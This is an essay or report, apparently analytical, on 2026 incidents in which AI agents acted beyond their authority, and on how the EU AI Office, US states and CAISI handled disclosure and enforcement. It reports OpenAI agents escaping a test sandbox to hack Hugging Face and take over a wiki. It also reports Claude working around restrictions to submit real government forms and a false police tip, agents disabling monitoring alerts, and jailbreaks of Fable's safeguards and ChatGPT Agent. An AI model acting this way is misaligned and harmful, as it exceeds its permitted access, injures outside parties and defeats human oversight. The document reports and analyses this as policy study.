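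California's legislators had chosen a narrow rule. According to a state Assembly analysis, changes to the bill meant that some types of incident would count only if they "actually result in harm". The San Francisco Public Press contrasted this with New York's original, broader bill. New York has since adopted California's definition, so a similar break-in there in 2027 would raise the same argument about deception, with less time to resolve it.

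State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before any agent escaped. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for a stronger SB 53.

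KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose data breaches when someone hacks them, but has no comparable rule for a company whose AI does the hacking. The victim can therefore have a greater duty to disclose than the developer.

### What OpenAI told the European Commission

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Gao reported his remarks on 13 August.

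The Commission had given a different account two weeks earlier. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic "bilaterally before they become public". Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) also reports remarks by Commission officials that day about the two incidents.

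If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission no later than 21 July, when it publicly accepted responsibility. It most likely did so in the week before that announcement, because Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July and KQED reported that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days afterwards.

Benifei may still have been right about his own experience. Companies don't have to send their reports to members of the European Parliament, so he could have read about the break-in on OpenAI's blog when the AI Office already had a private notice. There is no public evidence that the office passed on what it knew. OpenAI may also have informed the Commission only hours before publishing, in which case the official's account would be accurate but not very reassuring.

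A private warning may also not count as a formal report. GovAI writes that OpenAI notified the European authorities, as do Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has given the date of a formal filing.

That date would show whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI's engineers recognized their own agents on 17 July, for example, the report was due by 22 July. The informal notice might have met that deadline if it contained the necessary details.

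News reports in September added to the confusion because they disagreed about which incident OpenAI had reported. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, it was about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in and not the wiki incident.

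Both versions seem to come from the same remarks. Euractiv links its claim to its earlier story about Regnier's warning that incident reports are more than a "tick-box", a phrase that Reuters also quotes. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying "We have indeed received an incident report", which doesn't identify the incident. Reporters who had asked about the wiki could easily have assumed that he meant the wiki, and they may have been right.

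The published evidence is inconclusive, although it better supports the Hugging Face report. If Reuters is right, OpenAI was willing to report an event that caused no measurable damage, whereas if Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious case.

### Whether the AI Act required a report

In their article, Bastians and Herbosch consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

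GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. If another escape involved only experimental models, the argument for a duty to report would be much weaker, even if the agents did more damage.

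Sol's involvement strengthens the case but does not prove it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, after the US government asked for a delay, but the period METR studied began on 26 June, so Sol may have been unreleased when the test started. OpenAI also attributed most of the break-in to a research model that it never released. A company could argue that an experimental model's actions don't become reportable just because a commercial model helped.

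In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of cep, a European policy think tank, takes the opposite view from Bastians and Herbosch. He concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers also think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

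But the exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. OpenAI could say that it never planned to test anything on Hugging Face, so this was still a laboratory test, although one that went badly wrong. The AI Office could reply that the agents were acting in the real world once they reached another company's servers, whatever OpenAI had planned.

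The AI Office's reading seems closer to the purpose of a research exemption, which makes most sense while an experiment affects nobody outside the laboratory. OpenAI's reading may fit the text better, because "testing in the real world" normally means something a company does deliberately. Lawmakers are now discussing whether to update the Act to cover models that are still being tested.

Even without the exemption, OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was not a serious incident, because a serious incident must cause one of the harms the Act lists. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in that list vague or undefined. The most plausible category for the break-in is serious harm to property. In July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, which could affect how serious the harm was.

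OpenAI had good reasons to report the break-in even if it doubted that it had to. According to the Commission, as act legal notes, reporting a serious incident doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing. By the time OpenAI identified its own agents, Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack or was about to. The AI Office would also soon be able to impose fines. OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent, and its silence could have looked terrible later, so the filing is weak evidence that its lawyers thought the Act required it.

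### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident. According to the technology news site TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company instead classed the wiki takeover from the start as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways nobody intended.

These labels have no special status in the AI Act, but they can affect which team investigates and whether anyone asks a lawyer about deadlines. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches but none for misalignment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that no deadline clearly applied because the agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

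OpenAI did not disclose the wiki promptly, although a company can label an event as misalignment and still do so. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, later said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

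The next case involved RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw.

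A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report. The article's headline suggests that OpenAI broke the EU's rules, but according to the text, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

Whether OpenAI should have reported the incident depends partly on which account is right. If the agents only downloaded public files, they did something programmers do routinely. If they tried to attack the registry and failed, it was a near miss, which the AI Act does not require companies to report. A successful attack could have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but the published accounts describe only an attempt.

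I think OpenAI's decision not to report the RubyGems incident is easier to defend on the law than its silence about it. The company had the agents' logs, while regulators and the public had to rely on outsiders to find the incident. If OpenAI decided that nothing serious had happened, no official could check that decision at the time. According to Euractiv, the company's record suggests that it may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly.

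The Code gives companies some reason to look for such cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching software repositories and public forums. RubyGems is a software repository, and the wiki had become a forum for agents. Outside researchers revealed both cases.

Hennis also notes that signatories must reassess their safety frameworks when serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A failed attack on RubyGems could therefore have required a reassessment without requiring an incident report, although OpenAI would again have made that decision itself.

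### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic also had break-ins over the summer, when one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests, according to Constantin. The Commission official who spoke on 31 July said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed the Commission before the news became public. The official did not say whether either company had sent a formal incident report. Both companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and formally requested more.

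On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a separate set of cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude had taken actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

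The visa applications mentioned earlier show how an ordinary fault can lead to such an incident. According to Hoefer, Anthropic asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this in May and again in August, which suggests that nobody noticed or fixed the problem the first time. The department processed none of the 20 applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

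In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so detectives probably spent little time on it. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to the *Business Times* article *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

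Neither case fits California's definition, because nobody died or was injured and the model misled a police department or a government agency, not its developer. The EU definition is broader, but a spam-filtered tip and some incomplete forms are far less serious than major property damage or a disrupted power grid. Anthropic therefore went further than these rules clearly required when it disclosed the cases publicly.

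Anthropic's disclosure still depended on its own monitoring and judgment. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the two-month delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. If Anthropic took seven weeks to find the tip and one week to report it, better monitoring would help most. If it found the tip within a day and then spent two months deciding what to do, a strict deadline would help more. California's 15-day deadline and the Code's deadlines would address only slow reporting, because they start after the company knows something has happened.

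This also makes it hard to compare companies by the number of incidents they disclose. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but that other developers might have had them too. Meta has since disclosed unauthorized access by its own agents. A company that monitors its systems well and readily discloses what it finds can look more dangerous than one that rarely checks its logs. Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. In the case of the false police tip, the company even decided whether to call the police.

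## Information that authorities can demand

Companies decide which incidents to disclose, but officials can ask about the rest. The European Commission has powers designed for requesting such information and can fine a company that answers falsely. American state attorneys general rely mostly on subpoenas and general consumer-protection law. Officials in Europe and the United States used these powers after the incidents of summer 2026, and California eventually sued OpenAI.

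### The Commission's powers

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over the Act's rules for general-purpose models and delegates enforcement to the AI Office. A developer therefore answers to one European authority on these rules instead of 27 national ones.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To assess whether a provider complies with the Act |
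| 92 | Test the model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | After an intentional or negligent breach |

Under Article 91, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must already keep and for any additional information needed to assess compliance. For example, it could ask for a model's risk assessment and then for a list of everyone who can copy the weights, even if the company had never written such a list. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office may discuss the matter with the provider in a structured dialogue before sending a request. The scientific panel, the 60 experts who support the office, can also ask the Commission to send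 a request.

If the answers aren't enough, the European Commission can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, under which the Commission can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. This access matters because testing only a public chatbot would reveal more about its filters than about the underlying model, which may be able to explain how to attack a server even if the chatbot refuses.

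The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise, the provider could see the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, but it must first consider their ties to model providers, including any contracts from at least the past 12 months. This could count against some of the best-qualified people, since few have tested unreleased frontier models without working for or with a developer.

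Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with the Act, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a systemic risk, the last only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. A withdrawal stops further distribution, while a recall also ends the use of copies that customers already have. A recall would be fairly simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but close to impossible for one that thousands of people have downloaded. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

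When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Regnier was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce a plan to recall any model.

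The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs evidence that appears, at first sight, to show that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Fines for false or incomplete answers

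According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information* lists incorrect, incomplete and misleading information as grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the safety rules. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure.

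A company could be fined for negligently giving the AI Office an incomplete answer, even if nobody meant to hide anything. For example, the office might ask for every case since January in which a model left its test environment, and the legal department might list only three because nobody asked the security team, which had recorded a fourth. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* allows a company's outside lawyers to send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for it.

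Any fine would take months at least. The Commission must first open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each information request about that conduct restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

### The first requests, in August 2026

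The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which supports the August date. Some coverage makes the requests look later, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which appeared on 1 September and quoted a written statement by Virkkunen.

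The requests did not open formal proceedings either. The Commission's July regulation lets it use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, and lists requesting information and opening proceedings as separate steps. It is fair to say that the Commission is investigating, but a request alone does not mean it has begun the procedure that leads to a fine.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, while others had not because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. She did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

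The safety questions covered several subjects:

- how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

In October, according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That was probably the most uncomfortable question for OpenAI and Anthropic to answer after the summer's break-ins.

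The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler writes that only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions under Article 55, which covers testing, security and incident reporting. Virkkunen's account also suggests that not all of the companies received the security questions, although Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the impression that they did.

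Mätzler also infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. A company that had put this off would have had to catch up before the deadline in its letter.

The office called each letter a "simple" request. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can issue a decision that compels it to. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for AI, in which a company risks a fine only after it fails to answer a second request. Article 101 seems stricter, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. I think a provider would be unwise to assume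 it will get a second request before being fined.

The companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how candid they were. The AI Office needs enough experts to judge the answers, and those experts also have to read Model Reports and incident reports. Before the office's enforcement powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

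### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. It is unclear whether the requests that followed the companies' voluntary disclosures were among those made in August or came later.

In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says she disclosed that the two companies had received requests, but Constantin notes that she did not name them. Their names come from Euronews.

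The scientific panel had held a special meeting five days earlier, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

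Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption would matter most if the Commission tried to fine a company for a break-in. It is a weaker reason to refuse information, because both companies also sell models in the EU and must secure and monitor those. If a company can't keep an experimental model inside a sandbox, the AI Office can reasonably ask how well the company protects the weights of a model already on sale.

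A company could still object to a question that concerned only an unreleased model by arguing that the Commission didn't need the answer to assess compliance with the Act. The EU courts might have to decide. But the company's answer might show whether the exemption applies. In OpenAI's case, the AI Office would want to know exactly when GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale and what the model did during the attack.

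### The letter from 15 attorneys general

In the United States, the first coordinated demand came from the states. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter to OpenAI from 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, make sure that nobody punished staff for protected whistleblowing, and immediately stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them safely.

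The letter accused OpenAI of an "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products", according to City & State PA (2026). It also suggested that the company might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter did not order OpenAI to do anything, so the company could have continued testing without disobeying a court.

The request to preserve documents probably had the most practical effect. An American company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalize it for destroying any. After 3 August, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. It would have been wise to save the activity logs of all 1,200 or so agents, even if it normally deleted such records after a few weeks.

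The request to stop testing is harder to judge. OpenAI was trying to measure how well its models could hack, and developers are expected to assess such dangers under the state laws and the EU's Code. A long halt would leave the company and its regulators knowing less about the next model. The attorneys general allowed for this by asking only for a pause until OpenAI could show the tests were under control.

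Alabama, one of the signatories, reportedly also subpoenaed the company. Unlike the letter, a subpoena can compel a company to produce documents or testimony, because the state can ask a court to enforce it. A company can ask the court to narrow the demand, so the two sides often spend months negotiating over what it has to produce.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign the letter, but his office began its own investigation after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Politico revealed the investigation in early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices because the company had made binding security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in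 2025.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports two main claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that its dangerous practices make it a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or threatens the community as a whole.

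The court has not ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's account.

| What California alleges | What OpenAI says publicly | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored signs that agents had escaped | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge | OpenAI accepts that its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face |
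| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Its published reply does not address the number | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI officials |
| OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to | The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safety and security | It has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in | OpenAI has published a technical report and an independent one |

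The alleged figure of 80-plus losses of control is hard to interpret because the coverage doesn't explain how the state counted them. A loss of control could mean that an agent broke into another company, or that it ignored an instruction to stop and engineers shut it down a minute later. Even if the figure is right, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these cases, because it covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

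According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the state learned little it couldn't have read online. OpenAI might have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as legal privilege or unfixed security flaws, but it doesn't discuss them in its published reply.

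OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and the company's new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. His objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

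Neither Smalley nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53, although Bonta is the official who enforces it. One possible reason is that a Cal OES official had already testified that the hack did not meet the law's threshold, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have contradicted another state agency. The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't require Bonta to prove a catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

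Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it instead counted every misled customer and there were a million of them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organizations lost and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than any of these payments.

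The nuisance claim may be harder to win. The known damage fell mainly on Hugging Face, and OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company doesn't harm the whole community. Bonta answers that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, so the state shouldn't have to wait for a worse attack.

### Why companies hesitate to be candid

Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Regulators and other developers need this information, but after the lawsuit a cautious lawyer might advise a company to share less research of this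 kind.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's thin subpoena answers as evidence that it obstructed the investigation, so OpenAI has to defend itself over what it disclosed as well as what it allegedly withheld.

Information a company gives one authority can also hurt it in disputes with others. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attributed to its chatbot, including dangerous medical advice. The states' lawyers might want to see a frank internal assessment of why safeguards fail, even if OpenAI had written it for the AI Office. The Commission must protect business secrets, but it can use confidential information to prove that a company broke the Act.

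Companies have only limited rights to stay silent. In competition cases, the EU's top court has held that the Commission can't force a company to admit that it broke the law, but can make it hand over existing documents and answer factual questions. The same principle would probably apply under the AI Act. In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects individuals, not companies. Confidential legal advice is protected separately, which gives a company a reason to investigate an incident through its lawyers. But that can make it harder for engineers to share what they learned with outsiders who face the same problem.

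Victims also have reason to be careful about what they give authorities. If Hugging Face gave the AI Office its server records and the Commission later opened proceedings against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside lawyers and experts could normally see those records. The lawyers and experts would have to keep them confidential and use them only for the case, but a small company might still hesitate to hand over details of its security.

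A company can reduce the risk by separating facts from legal conclusions. It can promptly give an authority the logs, a timeline and a list of the models involved, and argue later about whether the event was foreseeable or unlawful. The facts could still help the authority win a case, but supplying them early helps the company defend itself against a charge of concealment and lets the authority start working on the safety problem before a court decides who was at fault.

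## Government access to models before release

Developers also let some governments test models before release. The United States and Britain arranged this through voluntary agreements. In June 2026, however, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Critics argue that American developers now need permission to release their most capable models, but the White House denies this.

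### The testing agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into testing and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding.

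Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026, which CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies named, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US laboratory now took part.

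Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can use these versions to find out what the model can do, but they need the finished product with its safeguards on to find out how easily a criminal could use those capabilities.

The testers give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with text that hijacked the agent could take control of the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed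 the flaws within one business day.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should help test models before release, and Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025.

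The British testers can also get unusually deep access. When they examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the company gave them a version of its model that did not refuse requests and let them read the internal reasoning of its safety monitor. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said some led to engineering fixes and others to further training of its filters.

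Neither institute can delay a release under these agreements. If CAISI found a serious flaw the day before a launch, the company could launch anyway. It would have good reason to wait, because it would have to explain itself if someone later exploited a flaw that government testers had reported. But a company under pressure from competitors can give the testers too little time to find anything.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

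In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The organizations would use the model to secure their own software in a program called Project Glasswing. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

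Anthropic discussed the consequences with many parts of the government besides CAISI. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), it wrote that it had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach that became the June executive order. The officials came from the Treasury, the Commerce Department, national security agencies, and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Ten weeks before 30 June is 21 April, so this account doesn't establish what Anthropic had told officials before it announced the model.

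No law clearly required Anthropic to warn the government privately about Mythos. The state laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, and a model's ability to hack is not in itself an incident. Anthropic may have had to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using Mythos internally, but that summary would have been due on a quarterly schedule and would not have gone to the agencies that defend federal networks. If Anthropic had put the model on the EU market, its test results would have belonged in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office.

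### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on 2 June to make this kind of contact more regular. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
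2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. If officials received a model on 1 March and used the whole period, partners could have it on 31 March, but the order sets no date for public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

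The test for coverage is also narrower than the state laws' idea of catastrophic risk. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not be covered. However, a model could be covered even if it was trained with less compute than the states' threshold.

The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system. It sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part and no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. Within two weeks, officials had used other means to take a model off the market.

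| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
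| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI's planned date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

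Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This is good evidence that these particular results gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison, and it had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

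The episode also showed a limit of testing before release. The US government, the British institute and private testers had helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Amazon's technique was much narrower. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find such bypasses, but the government had no published standard for deciding which were serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

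Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable passed the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted. That would make the withdrawal harder to justify, although the department may have had other evidence.

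The department lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X, as reported by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had made several promises:

- to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand to help
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
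- to share its reports on threats with the government before publishing them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research

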